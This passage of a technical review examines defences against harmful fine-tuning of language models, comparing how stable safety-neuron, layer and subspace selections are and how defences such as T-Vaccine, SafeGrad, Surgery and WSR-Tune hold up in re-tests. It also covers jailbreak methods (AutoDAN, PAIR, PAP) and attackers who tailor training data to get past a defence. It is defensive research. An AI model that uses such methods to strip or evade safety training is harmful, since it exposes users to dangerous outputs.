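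In the second column of results, removing the general-ability weights lowered the overlap for every method and model. The overlap would not have changed if these weights were equally common among the shared and unshared members, so they are more common among the weights the datasets agree on. However, the lower overlap exaggerates the remaining disagreement. If 40 of the 80 shared weights in the example also matter for general ability, removing them lowers the overlap from 0.29 to 40/240 = 0.17, yet each selection still shares 40 of its remaining 60 weights with all the others.

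The source of the data mattered more than the number of datasets. For neurons on Llama-3-8B, with general-ability neurons removed, adding another PKU-SafeRLHF sample as the tenth dataset lowered the overlap by only 3.3%. When Li, Su and colleagues added the original dataset last instead, the overlap fell by 23.7%. The overlap across all ten datasets was 0.19, so the nine samples from one source must have had an overlap of about 0.25. A provider that tests stability only with samples from one collection will therefore overestimate it.

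They also built datasets that each covered a single kind of harm, such as drugs or cybercrime. For SNIP and Wanda, datasets with more similar text tended to produce more similar selections, with correlations of 0.51 to 0.77. The correlations were only 0.12 to 0.28 for neurons. The SNIP and Wanda figures come from five categories, which make only ten pairs, and the SNIP correlations on Llama-2-7B-chat were not statistically significant.

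NLSR's instability may have a different cause. It selects large entries in the two LoRA matrices, B and A, but many different pairs of matrices have the same product. Swapping two columns of B and the matching rows of A moves the large entries but leaves BA unchanged. Two training runs could therefore change the model in the same way, yet the selected entries could overlap little. Comparing the products and repeating the training on the same data with another seed would show how much of the disagreement comes from the harmful prompts.

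### The edges of the safety layers

In the search for safety layers, only the exact edges of the block were unstable. Li, Su and colleagues fixed the lower edge and searched for the upper edge by counting mistaken refusals on three sets of harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

The results depended on the prompts. For Llama-2-7B-chat, refusal counts peaked with the upper edge at layers 16, 20, 24 and 29, whereas the original study put the edge at layer 14. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they peaked at layers 13, 16 and 28, whereas the original edge was layer 12. Gemma's curve was too smooth to locate an edge, and Phi-3 had no clear minimum on the two new prompt sets.

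Errors by the GPT-4 judge are unlikely to explain all this, because its labels agreed closely with those of a human. Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect) was between 0.88 and 0.98. Some detail of the original set-up probably differed, since neither GPT-4 nor a search for refusal phrases reproduced the original refusal count, even for the unmodified Llama-2 model. Li, Su and colleagues suggest that a safety region might not have a precise boundary.

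They present their findings as a diagnosis of consistency and do not claim that unstable regions make poor defences. They also did not test layer gradient norms, so the figures do not directly show whether T-Vaccine's selection is stable. A comparison with the NLSR experiments suggests that a more stable selection is not always more useful. Wanda's selections overlapped far more than SNIP's, yet restoring the weights that each chose reduced the harmful score by almost the same amount.

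### Looking for directions that serve safety alone

Safety could also depend on directions in weight space, each of which combines many weights. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for such directions in five Llama and Qwen models. They subtracted the weights of each base model from those of its aligned version, split the difference into directions by singular value decomposition, and kept those with the largest singular values. They made a second set the same way from models they had trained only on safe answers.

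Next they fine-tuned the models on either 20,000 mathematics problems or 4,000 harmful examples, and kept only the part of each update that lay along the chosen directions. Directions specific to safety should have captured more of the harmful update than of the mathematics update. The chosen directions captured equal shares of both, and no more than random directions did.

The alignment directions affected behaviour more than random ones did, preserving more of both the gain in mathematics and the harm. Ponkshe and colleagues infer that any change in these directions affects the model strongly. The difference from random directions was sometimes small. With three-quarters of the directions kept, Llama-3.2-1B had a harmfulness score of 3.66 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.55 and 3.56 for two random controls. The smallest Qwen model scored 1.90, compared with 1.92 and 1.83 for the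 controls.

A second experiment, closer to a real defence, trained on mathematics data with 20% harmful examples and then removed the part of the update along the alignment directions. This reduced harmfulness about as fast as removing random directions, but it reduced mathematics accuracy faster, so the supposed safety directions were a worse choice than random ones. In a further experiment, the updates from harmful and safety training were never the most similar pair. In another, harmful and harmless prompts produced overlapping hidden states.

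These results weaken the case for Safe LoRA, which relies on the same difference between aligned and base weights, and are consistent with the suspicion that it works partly by shrinking the update. Ponkshe and colleagues also argue that projection is unlikely to reduce harm without a comparable loss of performance, but their experiments do not establish this for every projection method. They applied fixed directions to a finished update, whereas SPF, which recomputes its directions at every step, lost almost no mathematics accuracy.

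### Panacea: the harmful gradient in other models

Layers are easier to compare across methods than individual weights, because a model has only a few dozen layers. In T-Vaccine, the harmful gradient norm was larger in the first 20 layers of Llama-2-7B than in the last ten. A later defence can be used to check whether this pattern holds elsewhere.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Panacea*, repair the model after fine-tuning. They had noticed that adding random noise to the weights reduced harmful answers but also damaged the customer's task. Panacea instead adds the change that raises the harmful loss fastest:

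ε = ρ ∇h(w) / ‖∇h(w)‖

where h is the loss on harmful data and ρ sets the length. During fine-tuning, the method also trains the weights so that this change will have a large effect at the end. On GSM8K with a harmful ratio of 0.1, the results were as follows.

| Model | Harmful score, no defence | Panacea without the final perturbation | Panacea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 45.8 | 44.3 | 20.1 |
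| Gemma-2-9B | 37.8 | 39.6 | 10.7 |
| Qwen2-7B | 12.5 | 14.1 | 5.2 |

Almost all of the protection came from the final perturbation, and accuracy changed little. Wang and colleagues then added up the size of the perturbation in each layer. The perturbation was concentrated in the early layers of Llama-2-7B, was larger in the middle and final layers of Gemma-2-9B, and grew towards the last layer of Qwen2-7B. They conclude that each model has its own safety-critical layers.

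In the formula, the perturbation is a rescaled gradient of the harmful loss, computed on one batch at the end of training, so its size in a layer is essentially another harmful gradient norm. Unlike T-Vaccine's score, it uses the gradient with respect to weights instead of hidden states, and it comes from a model that has already been fine-tuned. The two scores agree on Llama-2-7B, but the pattern of strong early layers does not hold on the other two models, so a provider should not copy a list of layers from Llama-2 to another model. T-Vaccine avoids that mistake by computing a new ranking for each model.

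Neither profile proves that the layers with large gradients matter most for refusals. Wang and colleagues compared the full perturbation with none. Applying the perturbation only to the layers where it is largest, and then only to the others, would test whether the profile predicts which layers provide the protection.

### Probes and attention sinks

Some criteria don't use gradients. *Representation Noising* (2024) presents RepNoise, a defence that tries to remove usable information about harmful tasks from the hidden states. The paper examines where a model holds such information by training a linear probe, a simple classifier, on each layer's hidden states to predict whether an answer was harmful. *Surgery*, by Liu and colleagues, reports that accuracy was highest around layer 10.

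Probe accuracy is a poor guide to how safe a model is. In one version of RepNoise, the average accuracy was only 0.003 lower than in the undefended model, and after an attack it was lower still by 0.006. The paper notes that probes can pick up spurious correlations. A different test of RepNoise pointed to different layers. According to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), freezing the lower layers during RepNoise training removed nearly all the protection, while freezing the upper layers had almost no effect.

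*Surgery* uses attention sinks. Each layer contains attention heads, which determine how much each token draws on the others. A sink is a token, often the first, that receives far more attention than its meaning justifies. Liu and colleagues define a head's sink divergence as

d = (average attention to the sink on harmful answers) − (average attention to the sink on refusals)

The defence adds a penalty on positive values of d during the customer's fine-tuning. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct with GSM8K and a harmful ratio of 0.1, the harmful score was 8.9, compared with 27.6 without a defence, 14.8 with Lisa and 18.5 with SafeGrad. The paper concludes that heads with positive divergence cause harmful behaviour, but its evidence is reported inconsistently. According to the heading for one experiment, switching off these heads made the model safer, but according to the description below it, the model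 became less safe.

After training with the penalty, the divergence remained larger in the early layers of Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B. Liu and colleagues infer that early layers play a bigger part in learning from harmful data. A simpler reading is that the penalty had less effect on those layers, which may or may not be the ones refusals depend on most.

*Surgery* also offers evidence on whether a defence needs a stable selection. Besides sink divergence, Liu and colleagues computed a second score for each head, the difference in the length of its output between harmful answers and refusals. Each score splits the heads into positive and negative groups of roughly equal size, but the two scores put 508 heads, about half, in different groups, which is about as many as unrelated scores would. Yet on Llama-3-8B, penalising the second score lowered the harmful score to 9.4, compared with 8.9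 for sink divergence. On Gemma-2-9B the gap was wider, at 11.6 against 8.2, but both were far below the undefended 27.3. Two scores can therefore select different heads as harmful and still lead to similar protection.

### Where harmless reasoning data change a model

In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for the layers that change most when harmless training weakens safety. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on 10,000 worked solutions in mathematics, code and general reasoning. Afterwards, the 3-billion-parameter model fulfilled 20.3% of harmful HEx-PHI requests, up from 10.0%, and the 7-billion-parameter model fulfilled 25.3%, up from 13.3%. The analysis covers only these two models because the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, a Gemma model and a Ministral model did not show the same pattern of losing safety while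 preserving reasoning.

For each layer they computed

ratio = (change in hidden states on harmful prompts) / (change in hidden states on harmless prompts)

Change in a layer was measured by whether it still placed the same examples close together after training. The change on harmful prompts was divided by the change on harmless prompts, so a ratio above 1 means that training changed the layer more for harmful prompts. T-Vaccine's norm and Panacea's profile lack this control for harmless prompts. The ratio peaked at 2.27 in layers 20 to 26 of the 3B model, which has 36 layers, and at 1.50 in layers 15 to 19 of the 7B model, which has 28.

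Zhu and colleagues then tested these layers with a defence that finds the direction in hidden states separating refusing from complying, and penalises movement along it during fine-tuning. In the 7B model, penalising layers 15 to 19 lowered the harmful rate to 11.3%. In the 3B model, penalising layers 20 to 26 stopped nearly all movement there but did not restore safety, because the later layers still moved as much as before. The harmful rate returned to 10.0% only after they extended the penalty to layers 19 to 32.

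This is an example of the compensation that might explain why freezing scattered weights failed. A selection can therefore be too small even when the layers it picks really do change. But widening the selection does not always help. In the 7B model, extending the penalty to layers with a ratio below 1 made safety worse.

### Do the criteria disagree?

The layers that stand out, sorted by model, are as follows.

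| Model | Criterion | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Harmful gradient norm, hidden states (T-Vaccine) | First 20 of 32 |
| Llama-2-7B | Size of the learned perturbation (Panacea) | Early |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | Refusals lost when safety neurons are off | First 10 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | Prompt gap and mistaken refusals | 6 to 14 |
| Llama-3-8B | Prompt gap and mistaken refusals | 6 to 12 |
| Llama-3-8B | Mistaken refusals, one layer at a time (LARF) | 13 |
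| Llama-3-8B | Attention-sink divergence (*Surgery*) | Early |
| Gemma-2-9B | Size of the learned perturbation (Panacea) | Middle and final |
| Qwen2-7B | Size of the learned perturbation (Panacea) | Final |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Hidden-state change under reasoning data | 20 to 26 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hidden-state change under reasoning data | 15 to 19 of 28 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mistaken refusals, one layer at a time (LARF) | 18 |
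| Qwen2.5-14B | Attention-sink divergence (*Surgery*) | Early |

Liu and colleagues list seven earlier criteria in *Surgery* and judge that they largely agree on the early and middle layers, but this holds only loosely. "The first 20 layers" covers most of Llama-2-7B, so many narrower selections fit inside it. Layers 1 to 10 and layers 6 to 14 share only five of the 14 layers they cover together, an overlap of 0.36. The list also includes Panacea, whose results for Gemma and Qwen point to other layers.

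Qwen2.5-7B provides better evidence of agreement. LARF chose layer 18 and Zhang's DataShield chose layer 19, both within the narrow band that Zhu and colleagues found, though the groups may number layers differently. All three methods use the model's responses to harmful or harmful-sounding prompts, and two of them directly compare refusing with complying.

Much of the remaining disagreement probably arises because the criteria measure different things. A harmful gradient norm measures how much the harmful loss changes when a layer changes. A probe measures how easily a classifier can detect harmfulness from a layer, and the ratio of hidden-state changes measures where one round of training had its effect.

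Zhu and colleagues trained one probe to classify prompts as harmful or harmless and another to predict whether the model would refuse. After fine-tuning, the first probe's accuracy stayed at about 0.98, but the second's fell to the level of always guessing the more common outcome. Someone relying on the first probe would have concluded that fine-tuning left safety intact.

Differences between models also matter, as Panacea's results show. Most of these studies examined different models, so comparing the results in the table does not fully separate the effect of the model from that of the criterion. Computing all the criteria on the same three or four models would separate the two effects and need little training.

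### A procedure for checking a selection

A provider can check its own selection in six steps:

1. Compute the score on two random halves of the same harmful dataset. If the method involves training, repeat it with another seed. The overlap between these selections is the most agreement that the provider can expect from new data.
2. Repeat the selection with harmful prompts from another source and with single categories of harm. Report the average overlap between pairs as well as the overlap of all the sets. For layers, compare the whole ranking, since a cut-off can turn a small change in score into a different selection.
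3. Compute the same score on harmless text with answers of similar length. If the safety selections overlap with these as much as they do with one another, the score is finding weights or layers that matter for almost any text.
4. Repeat the comparison on every model that needs protection, and again after a short round of fine-tuning.
5. Run the defence with the original selection, with a selection from another dataset, and with a random one of the same size and arrangement. Use several seeds for each. If the two scored selections protect the model equally well and better than the random one, their disagreement does little harm.
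6. After fine-tuning with the defence, measure how much the model has changed outside the selection. If refusals have failed although the protected part has barely moved, extend the protection and test again.

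## Testing the defence under other models and attacks

Even a stable selection may not improve a defence, because the same intervention could work equally well on other layers or examples. To find out, researchers need to compare versions of the defence that differ only in the selection, then test on models and attacks that its designers did not choose.

### What a fair test includes

Suppose a defence perturbs eight layers with large gradient norms. Here are invented harmful scores for five versions of the model after the same attack:

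| Version | Harmful score |
|---|---|
| No defence | 40 |
| Perturb all layers | 30 |
| Perturb eight random layers | 20 |
| Perturb a fixed block of eight layers | 16 |
| Perturb eight layers chosen by gradient norm | 15 |

The full defence lowers the harmful score by 25 points, but perturbing random layers lowers it by 20. Choosing layers by gradient norm therefore gains five points over choosing them at random, and only one point over a fixed rule that needs no gradients. A defence that filters training examples needs a similar control, in which an equal number of examples is removed at random, because training on less data protects a model by itself.

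Few of the published defences have been tested against all these controls. T-Vaccine was compared with a fixed block of layers, which did as well as layers chosen by gradient norm, but not with random layers. NLSR, which restores weights after fine-tuning, and the example selection of Bach and colleagues both beat a random choice.

A test also needs enough prompts and several training runs. With 500 prompts and harmful scores near 15, two equally safe models can easily differ by four points from the choice of prompts alone. With the ten prompts that Akram and colleagues used, one answer changes the refusal rate by ten points. Results also vary between training runs. *Antibody* averages most results over three runs, but the main tables for T-Vaccine and SafeGrad give single figures with no measure of spread.

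The prompts that measure safety should come from a different source than the data the defence uses. The *Surgery* experiments show why. Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems mixed with 10% harmful data, and all the harmful data came from a collection based on BeaverTails. They then measured harmful scores on three sets of prompts:

| Test prompts | No defence | SPARD | SafeGrad | Surgery |
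|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 27.60 | 20.60 | 18.50 | 8.90 |
| HarmBench | 28.75 | 30.00 | 23.50 | 9.50 |
| SorryBench | 30.91 | 27.73 | 23.64 | 12.95 |

SafeGrad removed a third of the harmful answers on BeaverTails but only 18% on HarmBench. SPARD, which selects safety examples and uses them to correct the training updates, gave no protection on HarmBench.

### Vaccine and T-Vaccine in later papers

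No later group seems to have published a re-test of T-Vaccine. *Antibody* describes it as a memory-efficient improvement on Vaccine but does not include it in the main comparisons, *Surgery* compares only defences that act during the customer's fine-tuning, and Akram and colleagues tested only Vaccine, Booster and their combination. The best available substitute is Vaccine itself, which several groups have re-tested:

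| Experiments for | Model | User task | Harmful ratio | Plain alignment | Vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | Llama-2-7B | SST2 | 0 to 0.2 | 53.24 | 46.44 |
| Booster | Llama-2-7B | SST2 | 0.1 | 33.70 | 28.30 |
| T-Vaccine | Llama-2-7B | SST2 | 0.1 | 30.94 | 23.75 |
| Vulnerability-aware alignment | Llama, 7B | Four tasks | 0.1 | 34.51 | 31.28 |
| NLSR | Llama-3-8B | SST2 | 0.01 to 0.3 | 61.1 | 61.9 |
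| Antibody | Llama-2-7B | SST2 | 0.2 | 36.29 | 44.16 |
| Antibody | Llama-2-7B | GSM8K | 0.2 | 23.94 | 23.60 |
| Antibody | Qwen2-7B | GSM8K | 0.2 | 14.54 | 18.17 |
| Antibody | Gemma-2-9B | GSM8K | 0.2 | 32.05 | 38.24 |

Vaccine lowered the harmful score by five to seven points in its designers' experiments and in those for T-Vaccine, but the other groups found anything from a gain of three points to a loss of eight. The harmful ratio explains part of this variation. In the *Antibody* experiments on GSM8K, Vaccine's small benefit disappeared as the share of harmful data grew. At a ratio of 0.05, Vaccine scored 7.15 and plain alignment 10.68, while at 0.25 they scored 29.33 and 27.85.

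The *Antibody* experiments used separate data for alignment, attack and testing, which may also have removed an advantage that Vaccine had in other experiments, but other settings differed too. Booster still worked, so defences applied only during alignment can succeed in this set-up.

These results weaken the case for T-Vaccine, because its advantage was measured against Vaccine, which often gives no protection when other groups test it. They don't show that T-Vaccine fails, since it clearly outperformed Vaccine in its own paper's experiments.

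### SafeGrad with all weights trained

SafeGrad, which removes the part of each training update that opposes the safety gradient, has had a more thorough re-test in *Surgery*. The test is not fully independent, because Tiansheng Huang is an author of both papers. Both groups trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 1,000 examples of SST2 mixed with harmful data:

| | SafeGrad experiments | Surgery experiments |
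|---|---|---|
| Harmful ratio | Average of 0.05 to 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Weights trained | LoRA | All |
| Passes through the data | 10 | 5 |
| Learning rate | 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Judge | Llama Guard 3 | BeaverTails moderation model |
| Score with no defence | 53.06 | 34.20 |
| Score with Lisa | 50.16 | 18.70 |
| Score with SafeGrad | 2.92 | 16.10 |

SafeGrad removed 94% of the harmful answers in Yi and colleagues' experiments but only 53% in the re-test. Lisa, which had been almost useless in their experiments, did nearly as well as SafeGrad in the re-test.

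Much of SafeGrad's apparent decline may come from the judge. In *Surgery*, Llama-3 scored 15.10 after training on harmless mathematics data without a defence, and 14.80 after training with a tenth of the usual learning rate and 10% harmful data. The BeaverTails judge therefore probably gives the original model a score of around 15. SafeGrad trains the model to imitate the original on harmful prompts, so it should not score much lower than the original. If the starting score was 15, SafeGrad prevented about 94% of the increase on SST2, the same percentage as the reduction Yi and colleagues measured. On GSM8K, where it scored 18.50 compared with 27.60 without a defence, it prevented about 72%.

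The same reasoning changes the comparison with Surgery, which scored 8.90 on GSM8K. A score well below the starting point means the defence made the model safer than it was before the customer's training. This is useful but different from resisting an attack, so a fair test should report the starting score from the same judge.

The re-test also varied the training settings. SafeGrad's harmful score stayed between 16.50 and 18.50 as the number of user examples rose from 500 to 2,500. At ten times the usual learning rate, its score was 22.70, compared with 43.20 without a defence. But with or without SafeGrad, the model solved only 8.70% of the mathematics problems at that rate, too few to be useful. With AsFT, a defence that discourages weight changes away from the direction of alignment, the harmful score at the same rate was 19.30 and the model solved 71.70% of the problems.

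SafeGrad reduced the harmful score more on Gemma-2-9B than on Llama-3, and slightly more on Qwen2.5-14B than on Llama-3. On Gemma-2-9B, it reduced the score from 27.30 to 9.50, while Lisa raised it to 32.20. On Qwen2.5-14B, SafeGrad reduced the score from 27.30 to 17.30. It also added more training time than the original experiments suggested. A training run on Llama-3 took 1.47 hours with SafeGrad, compared with 0.19 hours for undefended training and 0.24 for Surgery.

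### Harmless data followed by jailbreak prompts

Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, tested a different danger by fine-tuning six models on harmless mathematics problems and then using jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusals. Their attack success rate is an average over plain harmful requests and three kinds of jailbreak. AutoDAN optimises the wording automatically, PAIR has a second language model rewrite the request, and PAP uses persuasion.

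SN-Tune is a version of Zhao and colleagues' neuron-based defence, and WSR-Tune is Kim and colleagues' own method. The results on Llama-2-7B-chat for each kind of prompt were as follows.

| Defence | Plain requests | AutoDAN | PAIR | PAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SN-Tune | 0.00% | 17.69% | 45.58% | 45.46% |
| SafeInstr | 0.00% | 0.38% | 18.85% | 34.96% |
| SEAL | 0.00% | 4.23% | 16.92% | 29.85% |
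| WSR-Tune | 0.00% | 0.00% | 9.62% | 18.00% |

All four defences would have scored perfectly on a test that used only plain requests. Most of the defences against harmful fine-tuning have been tested only this way, so their low harmful scores are weak evidence of how the tuned model would respond to a determined user.

SEAL filters the user data with a learned ranking, and the averages over all four kinds of prompt also show how it performs on new models. RSN-Tune is the version of the neuron method that spares neurons needed for general tasks.

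| Model | No defence | SEAL | RSN-Tune | WSR-Tune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 20.78% | 12.75% | 20.73% | 6.90% |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 10.04% | 10.28% | 28.79% | 1.35% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 8.65% | 8.37% | 24.49% | 6.40% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 9.28% | 5.45% | 55.34% | 5.62% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3.62% | 4.34% | 38.31% | 2.68% |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 5.37% | 5.19% | 41.15% | 4.99% |

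SEAL clearly helped on two of the six models. Mathematics data did so little damage to Qwen and Gemma that neither is a good test of any defence.

In the re-test by Kim and colleagues, RSN-Tune left five of the models much less safe than no defence did, whereas Zhao and colleagues had found that it reduced the harmful score. Protecting some neurons should not by itself make a model less safe than protecting none, so the cause is probably something else in the set-up. Kim and colleagues chose a separate learning rate for each method. They also describe SN-Tune as freezing safety neurons during the customer's training, while Zhao and colleagues describe their method as extra safety training beforehand. The re-test may therefore not have followed the original procedure.

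Safety also needs to be compared at similar accuracy, because a model that learns little from the customer's data has little opportunity to become unsafe. On Llama-2-7B-chat, AsFT had an attack success rate of 5.27%, lower than WSR-Tune's, but the model solved only 19.71% of the mathematics problems, compared with 38.99% for WSR-Tune and 41.17% without a defence.

### A gradient mask in new coordinates

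WSR-Tune is itself a selection-based defence, and it addresses the problem that training can compensate for frozen weights by changing others. Suppose a row has the weights 3 and 1, and harmful prompts usually produce the inputs (1, 1), so the output is 4. If a provider freezes the first weight, training can still bring the output to 0 by changing the second to −3. The provider can instead represent the row by its average, 2, and half the difference between its weights, 1, and freeze the average. The output for (1, 1) is twice the average, so it stays at 4, while training can still change the difference to learn the customer's task.

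Kim and colleagues find such coordinates by running harmful prompts paired with refusals through the model and splitting each layer's inputs into their main directions. They express the layer's weights in these directions and, for each entry, add up the absolute gradients of the safety loss. By default, they freeze the 10% of entries with the largest totals and train the rest.

On Llama-2-7B-chat, the same gradient mask in the ordinary coordinates reduced attack success from 20.78% to 9.17%. Using the new coordinates lowered it further to 6.90%, so the mask alone accounted for most of the reduction. The new coordinates made a larger difference on a Llama-2-7B model with separate safety training, where fine-tuning on mathematics data did more damage. Attack success there was 53.84% with nothing frozen, 33.95% with 10% of the ordinary weights frozen and 14.67% with WSR-Tune.

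Kim and colleagues got better results from freezing scattered weights than Wei and colleagues or Li, Yao and colleagues did. One possible reason is that Kim and colleagues score weights by the gradient alone, so small weights are not missed as they are with SNIP. The customer's data and the safety tests also differed, so we cannot tell from these results whether a better score makes this kind of freezing work.

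Changing the share of frozen entries made little difference to WSR-Tune's attack success rate, which was 6.82% with 1% frozen, 6.90% with 10% and 5.59% with 20%. This could mean that most of the safety behaviour depends on a tiny set of entries. But the new coordinates could also protect the model without any freezing, because optimisers such as AdamW rescale each entry separately and so train differently when the coordinates change. The main experiments don't include a run in the new coordinates with nothing frozen or one with a random 10% frozen. Those two runs would show how much the gradient score contributes.

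### The durability study and models with public weights

Qi and colleagues had already warned, in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2025, first appeared in December 2024), that tests can make such defences seem more durable than they are. In several case studies, they re-examined TAR and RepNoise, two safeguards for models with public weights, and found that even evaluating these defences is very difficult. They recommend that researchers limit their claims to narrow, well-defined attacks that they have tested rigorously.

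*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa et al., 2025) reports that attackers cannot remove TAR's safeguards even after hundreds of training steps. In their T-Vaccine experiments, Liu and colleagues tested TAR and RepNoise against a 2,000-step attack on Llama-2-7B. At a harmful ratio of 0.4, the harmful score was 79.24 after plain alignment, 63.27 with RepNoise and 53.69 with TAR. TAR still helped, but more than half of the answers to harmful prompts were unsafe. This does not contradict the claim about hundreds of steps, but it shows that resistance over hundreds of steps does not guarantee resistance to a longer attack.

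Defending public weights is harder than defending a hosted service, because the attacker controls the training. SafeGrad, Antibody's example weights and every data filter work only if the person training the model chooses to use them. Of the gradient-based selections, only those made before release, such as T-Vaccine's, could still have an effect. An attacker could also choose a learning rate or training length that the designers never tried.

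The later paper *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues that people who run a model themselves may not need to fine-tune it, since they can manipulate its prompts or internal states with far fewer resources. It evaluates three models, none of which uses gradient-based selection, and the largest has 9 billion parameters.

### Conditions tested and untested

The main experiments on the best-known selection methods leave these gaps:

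| Condition | Tested | Not tested |
|---|---|---|
| Large share of harmful data | T-Vaccine up to 0.4; SafeGrad and Antibody up to 0.25; SPF on harmful data alone | T-Vaccine, SafeGrad and Antibody on mostly harmful data |
| Harmless data that strongly weaken safety, such as Alpaca or Dolly | LARF, both DataShields, moderate-norm selection | T-Vaccine, SafeGrad, Antibody |
| Other learning rates | SafeGrad, Antibody | T-Vaccine |
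| Longer training | Antibody up to 100 passes; SafeGrad with up to 2,500 examples | T-Vaccine |
| All weights trained | SafeGrad, SEAL, WSR-Tune | T-Vaccine, Antibody |
| Jailbreaks after fine-tuning | SEAL, RSN-Tune, WSR-Tune | T-Vaccine, SafeGrad, Antibody |
| Larger models | SafeGrad at 14 billion parameters; LARF and Wu's DataShield at 27 billion | T-Vaccine above 7 billion; Antibody above 9 billion; all methods above 27 billion |
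| An attacker who knows the selection rule | Apparently none | All methods |

Among defences that act on layers, weights or training updates, the largest model with published results appears to be Qwen2.5-14B. Filters have been tested on models of up to 27 billion parameters, because a provider can score the data with small models and train a large one on what remains. But the filters Wu and colleagues tested at that size use hidden states, so their results provide little evidence about whether gradient scores would work there.

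In the *Panacea* experiments, the layers with the largest harmful gradients differed even between models of similar size, so results on small models are a poor guide to large ones. A provider with a 70-billion-parameter model would have to compute a new selection and compare it with random and fixed selections on that model. The attack should include data written by someone who knows the selection rule, because customers can keep adjusting their data until it gets past the defence.
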